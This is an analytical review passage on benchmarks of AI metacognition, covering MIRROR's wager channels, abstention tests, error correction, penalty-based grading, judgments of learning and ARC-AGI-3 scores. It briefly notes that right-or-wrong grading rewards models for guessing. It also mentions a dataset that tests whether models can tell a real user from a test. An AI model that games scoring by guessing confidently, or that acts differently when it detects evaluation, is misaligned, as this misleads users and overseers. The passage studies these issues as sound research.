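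| 3 | changing what one does | models mostly go ahead where they are weak |

The level 2 result is consistent with models averaging probabilities when they should multiply them. If a model is right 80% of the time in one domain and 70% in another, and the two are independent, it will get both parts of a task right about 56% of the time. A model that averages the two figures and reports 75% confidence will be overconfident.

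At level 3, Wang also found that models barely changed their bets after accurate feedback on their answers. But 9 of the 12 models with enough data reacted to whether the prompt made the evaluator sound positive or negative.

#### Five ways to respond

To avoid relying on one format, MIRROR asks about the same question in five separate conversations, which Wang calls channels.

| Channel | What the model can do | When a rational, risk-neutral model does it |
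|---|---|---|
| Wager | bet 1 to 10 points on its answer, and win or lose that amount | bets 10 if its chance is above 50%, otherwise 1 |
| Opt-out | answer for +3 or −1, or skip for +1 | answers if its chance is above 50% |
| Difficulty | try a hard question for +5 or −3, or an easy one for +1 or 0 | tries the hard one if its chance is above about 50% |
| Tools | use a calculator or search, ask an expert or flag the question for review | no points given |
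| Free response | answer without further instructions | evaluator counts hedges and caveats |

The wagers don't measure degrees of confidence. A model with probability p of being right gains an average of w(2p − 1) points from a bet of w, so the best bet is always the largest or the smallest. A model that is 60% sure should bet the maximum of 10. Wang counts that bet as 100% confidence when calculating calibration error, so a rational model would look badly overconfident. Wang acknowledges that the rule is not strictly proper, meaning it doesn't reward honest reporting of confidence, and bases the main claims on other results.

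Wang also cites the "MIRROR gap" as evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. By its formula, the gap is the difference between a model's accuracy in the wager format and in the free-response format. Models were on average about 17 points more accurate when they had to bet, which shows how much the format matters.

The five channels also agree little about which questions are hard. The average rank correlation between them was 0.36 for DeepSeek R1 and below 0.17 for the other seven models, two of which had slightly negative averages. If all five channels measured the same self-knowledge, the correlations should be much higher. An evaluator who used only one channel could reach quite different conclusions about the same model depending on which one they chose.

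#### From self-knowledge to action

In the main experiment, Wang gave the models the two-part tasks and recorded whether they went ahead, used a tool or deferred to someone else. A domain counts as weak if the model's free-response accuracy there is below its own median. The confident failure rate is the share of task parts in weak domains where the model went ahead alone and was wrong. The experiment has four conditions, each giving the model more help or less freedom.

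| Condition | Average confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model gets no extra information | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores in each domain | 60.5% |
| It also gets instructions on how to use the scores | 51.4% |
| An outside program decides, using the scores | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores made no measurable difference, while instructions reduced failures by about 9 points. Wang concludes that the models' weakness is in control, not monitoring. The second condition supports this, because the models fail to use knowledge the experimenter gives them. But they may have had a reason to go ahead anyway, since trying is sensible if the task doesn't penalize a wrong answer more than asking for help.

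The 76% drop between the first and last conditions is much less informative. The program takes weak-domain tasks away from the model, and the confident failure rate counts only the model's failures in weak domains. The drop therefore follows largely from how the rate is defined, and in one of Wang's comparisons the program reduced the rate to zero. The drop also varies within the paper, from 76% here to 62% in a comparison with earlier benchmarks and 53% in a check of how to define weak domains.

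The share of tasks that end in a right answer is a better measure of whether the program helps. It rises from 43% to 75% if whoever receives the escalated tasks always solves them. In a more realistic trial, where the people and tools that received them were right only half the time, the share rose from 37% to 47%. The program escalates 54% of the task parts, 39% of which the model would have got right by itself.

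Some domains may have been wrongly identified as weak. Llama 3.2 3B had 42.6% accuracy in free response, above DeepSeek V3's 39.2%, although DeepSeek V3 is more than 200 times larger. That is hard to explain unless the automatic marking missed many correct answers. If so, some of the scores that models ignored in the second condition were misleading, and ignoring them was not always a mistake.

Wang also tested 20 people, who had no confident failures, compared with 39% for the best model. But the people had scored near the maximum on the basic questions, so they had hardly any weak domains in which to fail. Harder questions would make the comparison fairer.

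### GAUGE and MEDLEY-BENCH

GAUGE (*Measuring the Gap Between What LLMs Know and What They Do About It*), a grand-prize winner in DeepMind's hackathon, has a similar aim. According to Eros Innovation, it tests a model over several turns in three stages, with questions on mathematics, logic and facts. It measures how accurately the model assesses its confidence, whether the model behaves differently when unsure, and whether the two are connected. The researchers tested eight leading models from four families.

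The last measure is the most useful, because a model can be well calibrated and abstain often and still abstain on the wrong questions. But the company's announcement doesn't explain the stages, name the eight models or give scores. The company says a model may express uncertainty accurately yet act with unjustified confidence, which is the problem GAUGE was built to detect. Without scores, outsiders can't tell how common that problem was among the eight models, so the prize is evidence only that the judges liked the design.

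MEDLEY-BENCH also has a three-step procedure, described in more detail. A model analyzes a problem, revises its analysis when prompted to review it, and revises it again after reading answers from eight AI analysts. Comparing these versions separates changes that come from the model's own review from changes that come from social pressure. Without that separation, a model that gives in to any objection can look as if it were correcting itself. MEDLEY-BENCH's paper, *Behavioral Metacognition Under Social Pressure*, describes a gap between knowing and doing across 35 models and 130 problems, and reports that the gap persists in larger and newer models.

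### Questions that have no answer

Abstention benchmarks usually include questions that nobody should answer, rather than asking models to bet. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, several reasonable interpretations or outdated information. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training focuses on.

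*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examined why reasoning models try to answer unsolvable problems. It found that the models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable, but often don't decline to answer when it isn't. If so, training them to act on what they already recognize would help more than teaching them to recognize more kinds of unsolvable problem. Both studies are from 2025, so they don't show whether the newest reasoning models still have this weakness. The drop that *Free Energy Heuristics* found in 2026 with longer reasoning suggests that at least some do.

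Most of these questions test whether a model notices a fault in the question. A model may also need to abstain because a valid question is beyond its knowledge. *I-CALM* draws this distinction and notes that much of the research concerns questions without a valid answer. A model could learn from examples to spot false premises and still be unable to tell which birthdays it has memorized. Moran and Whiting found that models judge questions more than themselves, so good results on AbstentionBench might not carry over to ordinary questions.

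A model that declines every question gets full marks on a test made up only of unanswerable ones. Evaluators therefore have to include similar questions that have answers and count how often the model declines those.

### Noticing and fixing mistakes

A model that doubts its answer should sometimes look for the mistake and fix it instead of abstaining. A test of error monitoring has to withhold feedback on whether the answer is right, because a user who tells the model it is wrong has already done the monitoring. The test should also score noticing a mistake separately from correcting it.

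Whether rechecking helps depends on how often the model spoils answers that were right. Let a be its accuracy, f the share of wrong answers it fixes and s the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)f − as

Suppose that when a model rechecks its answers, it fixes 25% of its mistakes and changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. If it starts at 70% accuracy, rechecking every answer raises accuracy by half a point. If it starts at 90%, rechecking every answer lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, because the model has few mistakes to fix and many right answers to spoil. Better models therefore need better monitoring, so that they recheck only the doubtful answers.

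Several small teams have published tests of this ability in 2026, though the evidence so far comes mostly from the makers themselves.

- SeaWolf-AI, in *FINAL Bench Released*, presents 100 tasks in 15 domains, with a score for recognizing a possible error that is separate from the score for correcting it. The post claims that no earlier benchmark measured whether a model knows it is wrong, which ignores the work on confidence since 2022.
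- *Does Your LLM Know When It's About to Be Wrong?* reports on 24 models and several hundred trick problems. Even the strongest models barely noticed their own mistakes when they wrote freely. The makers also trained small add-ons for 11 of the models to catch errors.
- *HalluMaze* has models find their way through mazes and recover from wrong turns. All 13 models recovered worse than a program that moves at random, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the newer Sonnet 4.6 (0.783 against 0.545).

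The add-ons could be the more valuable part of the trick-problem project. If a small add-on can detect errors that the model's text doesn't mention, information about those errors was available during the model's computation. But the doubt that *Masked by Consensus* raises about probes also applies to add-ons, which may only have learned which questions are hard for any model.

The maze result may be less bad than it sounds. A program that moves at random soon leaves a dead end because it never commits to a route, while a model with a plan may follow that plan too far. The model might still reach the exit more often, since the makers found that success and recovery were unrelated. Each model played only 60 mazes, and the page had not been peer reviewed. The difference between the two Claude models could reflect how closely each follows its plan more than how well it notices mistakes.

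### How grading rewards guessing

Models may answer too readily because most tests, like the training that Moran and Whiting describe, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. The penalty λ for a wrong answer is then 0, and so is the confidence cutoff for answering. On 1,000 questions that a model has a 10% chance each of getting right, guessing every time earns about 100 points more than always admitting ignorance.

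Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this makes hallucinations persist. Developers want high leaderboard scores, so they select and train models that guess, much as students do on an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. Adding a few hallucination benchmarks won't change this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. The paper therefore proposes changing the main benchmarks so that each question states how confident the model must be to answer, with a matching penalty for wrong answers. For a cutoff t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is the earlier formula solved for λ. A cutoff of 75% again gives a penalty of 3.

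Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. Suppose Model X answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while Model Y declines 25 and gets 65 of the other 75 right. Model X ranks higher under right-or-wrong grading. If each wrong answer loses λ points, Model X scores 70 − 30λ and Model Y scores 65 − 10λ, so Model Y ranks higher whenever λ is above 0.25. At λ = 3, Model Y scores 35 and Model X scores −20.

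Specialized tests have gone furthest in measuring whether models act on their own uncertainty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* varies the penalty for wrong answers. MIRROR lets models opt out, which scores better than answering when their chance of being right is below 50%. The task with hints in Cacioli's battery also scores declining above a wrong answer, and its cutoff would be 25% if the model couldn't ask for a hint instead.

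General measures do less to reward models for declining to answer when they are unsure. Humanity's Last Exam reports overconfidence separately and doesn't deduct it from accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring scheme limits wrong answers on SimpleQA, but that item is worth 4 points out of 100. Most of the other items penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank, so developers who want to raise the total have little reason to teach a model to decline.

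Penalties for wrong answers wouldn't turn an ordinary benchmark into a test of metacognition, because the score would still depend mostly on accuracy. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, a model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and never declines earns 80 points, far more than Model Y, even though it did nothing to distinguish the five questions it got wrong.

A better measure of self-knowledge is how much higher a model scores than the better of two blind policies, answering everything or declining everything. The accurate model gains nothing, since it answered everything. If Model Y would have got 5 of its 25 declined questions right, it would have scored −20 by answering everything and 0 by declining everything, so its gain is 35. To calculate this, evaluators have to make the model answer every question at least once, including those it would decline, as Ackerman did in the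 baseline test.

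## Which metacognitive abilities have the fewest tests

Most tests of metacognition so far check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, or whether the model declines, delegates or rechecks when it is unsure. Burnell and colleagues list ten sub-abilities of metacognition, and researchers have barely tested several of them.

### The ten sub-abilities

Four of the ten abilities are kinds of self-knowledge: knowing one's limitations, how one learns and what helps or hinders it, what one's memory contains (metamemory), and one's habits. Four are kinds of monitoring: estimating the chance that an answer or action will succeed (confidence calibration), tracking how well one is learning something new (judgments of learning), noticing errors, and judging where information came from (source judgments). The other two, correcting errors and choosing a learning strategy, are kinds of control.

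Some metacognitive abilities have been studied very little in language models. *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025) compared judgments of learning in three GPT models and 78 people. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested source judgments by asking six models which words they had produced. Tests of a model's knowledge of its own habits include the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024), *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) and the self-prediction experiments in *Looking Inward*.

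| Sub-ability | Tests | Private questions | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of limitations | MIRROR, MetaMedQA, AbstentionBench | none known | 20 people (MIRROR) |
| Knowledge of learning processes | none known | none | none |
| Metamemory | asking models in advance whether they can answer (Moran and Whiting) | none known | none known |
| Knowledge of behavioral patterns | Situational Awareness Dataset, *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, *Looking Inward* | none known | on some tasks |
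| Confidence calibration | many, including Humanity's Last Exam | yes, for Humanity's Last Exam | a few studies of narrow tasks |
| Judgments of learning | Huff and Ulakci, on people's memory only | none | 78 people |
| Error monitoring | FINAL Bench, Cacioli's battery | none known | none known |
| Source judgments | Ranjan and colleagues | none | an earlier study with the same word pairs |
| Error correction | FINAL Bench, MEDLEY-BENCH, HalluMaze | none known | none known |
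| Learning strategy selection | none of a model's own studying | none | none |

"None known" may soon be out of date, because small teams keep publishing new tests. None of the human samples is close to being as large and representative as DeepMind's protocol requires.

The imbalance also appears within individual tests. The metacognition task in Cacioli's battery has 90 questions, of which 66 test calibration. Detecting errors, predicting success beforehand and recognizing the limits of one's knowledge get eight questions each, so one answer changes the score for that ability by 12.5 points.

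### Judgments of learning

Suppose someone studies a list of faces paired with names. After each pair, she rates from 0 to 100 how likely she is to recall the name when she next sees the face. Later she takes the test. Arbuckle and Cuddy published an early experiment on such predictions in 1969, and the procedure is now standard.

To score the predictions, psychologists often use the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. They compare every item the person recalled with every item she forgot:

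γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of comparisons in which the recalled item had the higher rating, and D is the number in which the forgotten item did. Suppose she rated four names 90, 70, 40 and 20, and recalled the first and third. The recalled name had the higher rating in three of the four comparisons, so γ is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A γ of 0 means her ratings did not predict which names she would recall, and 1 means every recalled name had a higher rating than every forgotten one.

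*The Self-Reference Effect in Metamemory and the Role of Beliefs* describes the usual account, in which people infer these predictions from cues such as how common a word is or how large the print is, rather than reading them directly from memory. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* reports that predictions made after a delay are more accurate than immediate ones. A likely reason is that after a delay the person has to try to recall the name, and the attempt gives her evidence of whether she will remember it later.

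Huff and Ulakci used pairs of sentences in which the second was always a garden-path sentence, which misleads the reader at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." The first sentence either fitted it (Bill has chronic alcoholism) or did not (Bill likes to play golf). Each participant read 22 pairs, rated from 1 to 10 how memorable each second sentence was, and then picked out those 22 sentences from a list of 44. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o for the same ratings, 100 times per pair.

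Huff and Ulakci then measured how well each set of ratings predicted which sentences people recognized. For people's own ratings, the slope was 0.167 after sentences that fit and 0.104 after ones that didn't. For the models, it was between 0.013 and 0.045, never significantly above zero. They conclude that predicting memory item by item is a uniquely human ability.

The study does not support that conclusion. The models predicted other people's memory, while the people predicted their own and knew which sentences had caught their attention. Huff and Ulakci acknowledge this difference. In their survey, Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the study as testing whether GPT models can predict their own future memory, although the models never took a memory test. A fairer comparison would have asked people to predict a stranger's memory. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus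 others* treats predicting other people's memory as a separate and much less studied skill.

The statistical evidence is also weak. The human slope after fitting sentences has a 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.316, and GPT-4o's is −0.159 to 0.248. If we treat the estimates as independent, none of the six differences between people and models is statistically significant.

Models can learn to predict what people remember. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), models' ratings of how memorable words are had almost no correlation with human results before fine-tuning. Afterward, their ratings explained 53% to 59% of the variation in human results, compared with 28% for a simple formula based on each word's frequency and its number of meanings and synonyms. But this too tests predictions about human memory rather than the models' own memory.

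Testing a model's judgments about its own learning requires a system that can learn something and retain it. For a model that keeps nothing between sessions, the correct prediction is 0% for every item. That answer shows knowledge of the model's design, but γ is undefined because the model recalls nothing. If a product saves notes, the correct prediction depends mostly on whether it wrote the fact down. An evaluator who can train the model could come closer to the human experiment by fine-tuning it on invented facts and asking how likely it is to recall each one after further training. The evaluator would then train it on other material and test its recall.

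### The feeling of knowing

People can also judge whether something is in their memory when they can't retrieve it. In a 1965 experiment, Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions, had them judge whether they would recognize the answers they couldn't recall, and then checked those judgments with a multiple-choice test. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) explains that, in Nelson and Narens's account, this quick feeling of knowing can determine whether a person starts searching her memory.

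A machine version needs a way to find out whether a model holds an answer that it failed to give. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) does this by giving the model the first token of the answer as a cue. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the cue raised Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy from 83.2% to 91.6%, half of the possible improvement. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, rose from 6.7% to 29.0%.

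To turn this into a test of metamemory, an evaluator would ask the model before giving the cue whether a hint would help, then compare its predictions with the results. The cue is an imperfect measure because the first token also narrows down the possible answers, so a model that has no idea which composer wrote a piece can guess well from "Moz". The evaluator would need to measure how often the model guesses right when given the token without the question.

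### Source judgments

Someone who can't remember whether she locked the door or only thought about it has failed at a source judgment. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye named this kind of judgment reality monitoring in 1981. In their account, memories of real events contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined ones contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. In a typical experiment, people see some word pairs in full and make up the second word of others, and later say which words they saw and which they made up.

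Ranjan and colleagues gave this task to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 and four versions of Gemma 3, using word pairs from an earlier study of people. For half of the pairs, the model got both words and had to copy the second. For the rest, it got only the first word and had to make up the second. It then classified the second word as external or internal and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

When the models handled one pair at a time, they identified all of their own words correctly. This is weak evidence that they can tell where a word came from, because a model that always answered "internal" would get the same score, and the models did lean toward that answer. On words from the experimenter, Gemma 3 12B scored 47.9% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 100%.

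Many of the errors began earlier, when a model failed to copy the word it was given. Gemma 3 12B miscopied 63.2% of the words when it did all the steps in a single reply. If a model replaces the experimenter's word with its own, the question of where "the second word" came from no longer has a clear answer. Splitting the steps over several messages cut the miscopying to 10.4%, but the model then gave the right source for only 53.5% of the words it had copied correctly, compared with 100% in the single-reply version.

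In the second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. In some versions, the model was told after each response whether it had been right.

| Condition | Correct on the experimenter's words | Correct on the model's own words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Feedback removed the preference for "external" but left the average about the same, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With feedback, Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the six models, improved from a d' of 2.01 to 2.28 on the shorter lists, while Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, meaning it tended to give the wrong answer.

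Llama's confidence became misleading as its answers improved. With feedback on the shorter lists, its AUROC was 0.34, so its wrong judgments usually had higher confidence than its right ones. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in Llama's confidence between the two kinds of words. Its confidence became a better indicator of whether it was right when they looked only at the experimenter's words.

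An agent that mistakes its own earlier guess for something the user said may build on the guess without checking it. The experiment is only a first version of the test that agents need. The whole conversation was still in the model's context, so a model could in principle look up where each word came from. Its failures were therefore not failures of memory in the human sense. A harder version would use long tasks in which software summarizes or deletes old messages, and include information from documents, tools and other agents. It would also have people do the same task, since Ranjan and colleagues could compare their results only loosely with studies that had other designs. The six models tested date from late 2024 and early 2025.

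### Knowing how one learns and choosing what to study

In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who reread a passage several times expected to remember it better than students who practiced recalling it. A week later, those who had practiced recall remembered more. The students who reread were wrong about how they learn, and this row of DeepMind's taxonomy covers that kind of knowledge.

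No benchmark seems to test whether language models can predict which kind of help they would benefit from, but one could be built from existing work. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues that models generally benefit more from facts about a task than from instructions on how to do it, except in simple logical reasoning. An evaluator could ask a model which of the two would help it more on a given problem, test it with each, and check the prediction. The model would have to predict better than a rule that always chooses facts.

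Choosing a learning strategy means acting on such knowledge. Janet Metcalfe and Nate Kornell proposed in 2005 that people dividing their study time favor the items they are closest to learning over those they already know or find hopeless. Callaway and colleagues found something similar for searching memory, according to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025). They first measured how strongly each participant remembered each item. Participants then searched longer before giving up on items they were more likely to recall, and preferred the stronger memory when choosing between two items.

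That experiment would adapt well to reasoning models, with length of reasoning in place of time. The evaluator would estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly from repeated attempts, then check whether it reasons longest where more reasoning helps. Liu and colleagues report that, on related tasks, current models have only a limited ability to estimate how much further effort would help or to decide when to move on to another problem.

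For studying itself, an evaluator could give a system 40 new facts, test it once and allow it to review 20 of them. The useful measure is how much its choice of facts gains:

score = (own choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Suppose the system recalls 30 facts after reviewing the ones it chose, 24 after a random selection and 32 after the best one. It scores (30 − 24)/(32 − 24), or 0.75. Comparing the three selections requires resetting the system to its original state each time, which is easy with a model. A person can't be reset, so a human baseline would have to compare groups of people instead.

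The existing work measures other things. In *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025), a model plays a student who must decide before a monthly test whether to review three weeks of material or rest. The model is instructed to consider the student's motivation and habits, so a good answer fits the character, regardless of what the model itself has learned. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, a model reports its feeling of knowing before it attempts a problem, but a learned rule determines how that report is used. Cacioli's task with hints adapts Metcalfe and Kornell's work, but it tests when a model asks for help, and each question is a separate session, so nothing carries over.

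### Predicting one's own behavior

People are often wrong about why they act as they do. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. An outsider might have guessed the same explanations, so a test of self-knowledge has to compare a person's account with an observer's.

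*Looking Inward* applies this idea to models by asking a model what it would do in a hypothetical situation, then putting it in that situation. Other models are also asked to predict its behavior. Without special training, most models were no better at predicting their own behavior than that of other models. Llama 70B and GPT-4o tracked their own behavior better, but only GPT-4o did better than always predicting the most common answer, and it barely did so.

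After fine-tuning, models predicted their own behavior better than outside observers did, which Binder and his co-authors took as a sign of privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. Every model is most similar to itself, and once they controlled for similarity, being the same model gave no further advantage. The 2026 paper argues that a model has privileged access to the concepts it has learned, but that these experiments don't show that it is aware of its own processing.

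Song's objection is a good reason to include close relatives of the model, such as another version from the same training run, among the observers in these tests. If a model predicts itself better than we would expect from its similarity to these relatives, it has some knowledge of itself that they lack.

The Situational Awareness Dataset is broader. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, it tests whether models know facts about themselves and their training, can tell whether they are talking to a real user or taking a test, and can recognize text they wrote. It also includes instructions that a model can follow only if it knows something about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* reports that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 did somewhat well in Laine and colleagues' tests of predicting their own outputs. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* concentrates on questions that a model could answer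 with certainty only by running itself, which it can't do, so it has to estimate. Such estimates may be hard for reasoning models, since Liu and colleagues report that Marjanović and colleagues found DeepSeek R1 could not detect how long its own reasoning was.

One result suggests that models are quickly getting better at describing their own decisions. Liu and colleagues write that Cash and Oppenheimer asked models how much weight they had given to different factors in a decision. GPT-5 described its decisions about as accurately as people described theirs, while the older GPT-4o could not.

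#### Reports of internal states

Researchers can also test what a model reports about its internal activations, because they can check the reports by measuring or changing those activations. In one method, they add the activation pattern for a concept, such as "ocean", while the model is working on something else, and ask it whether it notices anything unusual. Liu and colleagues report that models sometimes identify the concept but the ability is fragile.

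Another method is based on neurofeedback, in which patients learn to change their brain activity by watching a live measurement of it. Li and colleagues gave models example sentences with scores computed from the models' own activations. The models then had to predict the score for a new sentence or shift their activations in a given direction. Models with about 8 billion to 70 billion parameters often did better than chance, but only for a small part of their activity. They did better when the measured pattern had a clear meaning.

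These tests come closest to measuring metacognition when it is defined as a process inside the system. But outsiders can't run them on most commercial models because the companies keep the weights private. Detecting an artificial signal may also have little to do with noticing an ordinary mistake.

### Why there are so few tests

A test of self-knowledge needs a new answer key for every model, unlike an ordinary benchmark, because one model may usually get a question right that another usually gets wrong. If an evaluator estimates a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 10 attempts, and the true chance is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 100 attempts per question, or 50,000 for a test of 500 questions, and the evaluator has to start again when the developer updates the model. One advantage is that a leaked key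 for one model is of limited use to another.

First-order accuracy also interferes with tests designed around something else. Ranjan and colleagues could calculate γ for only 4,410 of 9,600 possible cases, because in the rest the model was always right, always wrong or equally confident throughout, which left nothing to compare.

Judgments of learning, knowledge of learning processes and strategy selection all require a system that learns. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within a single conversation. Evaluators can test learning within a conversation, but those tests would not cover forgetting, which is why these abilities are useful to people.

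Companies can also train models to describe themselves. A model may state that it is unreliable at multiplying large numbers because its developer put that sentence in the training data, or because the claim appears on many web pages about language models. The statement may be true, but another model could say the same thing. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a new habit without ever describing the habit, then asking the model about it, so that no published description of the model could supply the answer. Liu and colleagues report that models can sometimes describe behavior they learned this way.

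Collecting human baselines is expensive for an independent researcher, though not for Google. Huff and Ulakci's experiment took about 15 minutes per person, and they kept 78 of the 109 people they recruited. Giving ten such tests to 1,000 adults would take 2,500 hours and cost $37,500 at $15 an hour, not counting return visits to test memory after a delay.

Researchers also disagree about what they are testing. Liu and colleagues find that "metacognition" can mean a model revising its output, judging its competence or changing strategy when a task changes. One benchmark in their survey, AwareXtend, tests awareness of capability, emotions and culture. Another, ObjexMT, has models infer the hidden goal of a conversation and state their confidence. Both may be useful, but their combined score would not measure any one ability.

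### How serious the shortage is

A critic could fairly object that metacognition already has plenty of tests. Researchers routinely measure calibration, and developers have strong commercial reasons to measure hallucinations. The abilities with many tests are also arguably the ones users need most, because a person who asks a chatbot about a medicine cares whether its confidence is justified, not how well it could plan its studies. On this view, DeepMind's claim of a large gap is true of a few abilities but misleading about metacognition as a whole.

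The table mostly supports this objection, though the rows with many tests still lack private questions and good human baselines. The case for testing the neglected abilities depends on how people use AI. Source judgments matter much more in a task that lasts for days, with instructions from several people and text from many websites, than in a single answer. Strategy selection will matter more if companies release systems that keep learning after training.

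A more basic objection is that metacognition may not be a separate ability. By DeepMind's own account, parts of it could belong under world knowledge or executive functions. Liu and colleagues describe a stronger view, that language models have no real metacognition and only reproduce the way people write about their thinking. That view is hard to test, but tests are still needed. Even if a model has no real metacognition, a user may need to know whether it will confuse its own guess with her instructions.

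The ten abilities may also have little in common. Psychologists disagree about whether human metacognition is one general ability or differs between subject areas, and Liu and colleagues cite early evidence that the efficiency of models' confidence varies by subject area. Cacioli found a correlation of 0.17 between how selectively models withdrew their answers and how often they answered without a hint, but with 20 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.57.

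If the abilities turn out to be unrelated, a single metacognition score in a cognitive profile would be misleading, and evaluators should report a score for each ability. To find out whether they are related, researchers would have to test many systems on all ten, which nobody can do while two of the abilities have no tests.

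## Measuring progress without faculties

A cognitive profile can be no better than the list of faculties it is based on, and some researchers prefer to measure progress without such a list. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. OpenAI, Scale AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measure how much real work systems can do. Hector Zenil of King's College London measures how well they find the pattern in data, without using people as the standard. In September 2026, after two executives announced that AGI had arrived, researchers had to rely mostly on measures like these to check the claim.

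### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough training data. Chollet (2019) instead defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". According to ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, this definition accounts for a system's priors (what it knows beforehand), its experience (how much practice it gets) and generalization difficulty (how different the new task is from what it has already seen).

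Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well. One has played 20 games and started with only a general idea of what cards are, while the other has played two million and its developers built expert strategies into it. They would score the same on a skill test, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

A faculty profile has the weakness Chollet describes, since its percentiles measure how well a system does a set of tasks. DeepMind treats learning as one of ten faculties, while Chollet treats it as nearly the whole of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence.

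#### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The first two ARC tests used static puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3, the system plays small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, nobody tells the system the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan its moves. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge from books helps little.

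The score depends on how many moves a system makes. Thinking between moves is free. If people typically need h moves to finish a level and the system needs a, its score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that needs twice as many moves as people scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game.

Systems that play very differently can therefore get the same total. A system that finishes the first three levels as efficiently as people, then gets stuck because it doesn't understand the later ones, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A system that understands the whole game and finishes all five levels, but uses 58% more moves than people, also scores 40%.

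The human comparison is also easy to misread. The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person might fail many of them. The baseline h is the median among people who finished the level, which excludes those who gave up. If five of ten people finish a level and a system matches the third most efficient of them, it has done better than seven of the ten. Matching the baseline is therefore harder than reaching DeepMind's median. The foundation's sample is also narrower than DeepMind's, since its testers came to a center in San Francisco.

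#### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Scores rose quickly after the test came out in March 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at launch | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | before July 24 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | September 3 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context features | September 3 | 99.9% |

The July score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder puts the previous record at 7.8%, though it also reports that Anthropic's Fable-class models scored around 20%.

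The last two rows describe the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The foundation's Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the adapter, Astra's score barely depended on how much it reasoned. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it.

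Much of the gap therefore comes from what Astra can remember between moves. To choose good notes, a model must predict what it will need later and would otherwise lose, which resembles metamemory in DeepMind's taxonomy. But the notes may also be too short to hold everything useful, however well Astra chooses them. The two scores can't distinguish poor choice of notes from lack of space, but a test aimed at memory or metacognition could.

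Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers discount the 99.9% because rival developers cannot use the adapter. That is a good reason not to rank companies' models by that figure, but a weaker objection to comparing Astra with people, who also remember their own reasoning from one move to the next.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating AI from people even after AI could finish the games.

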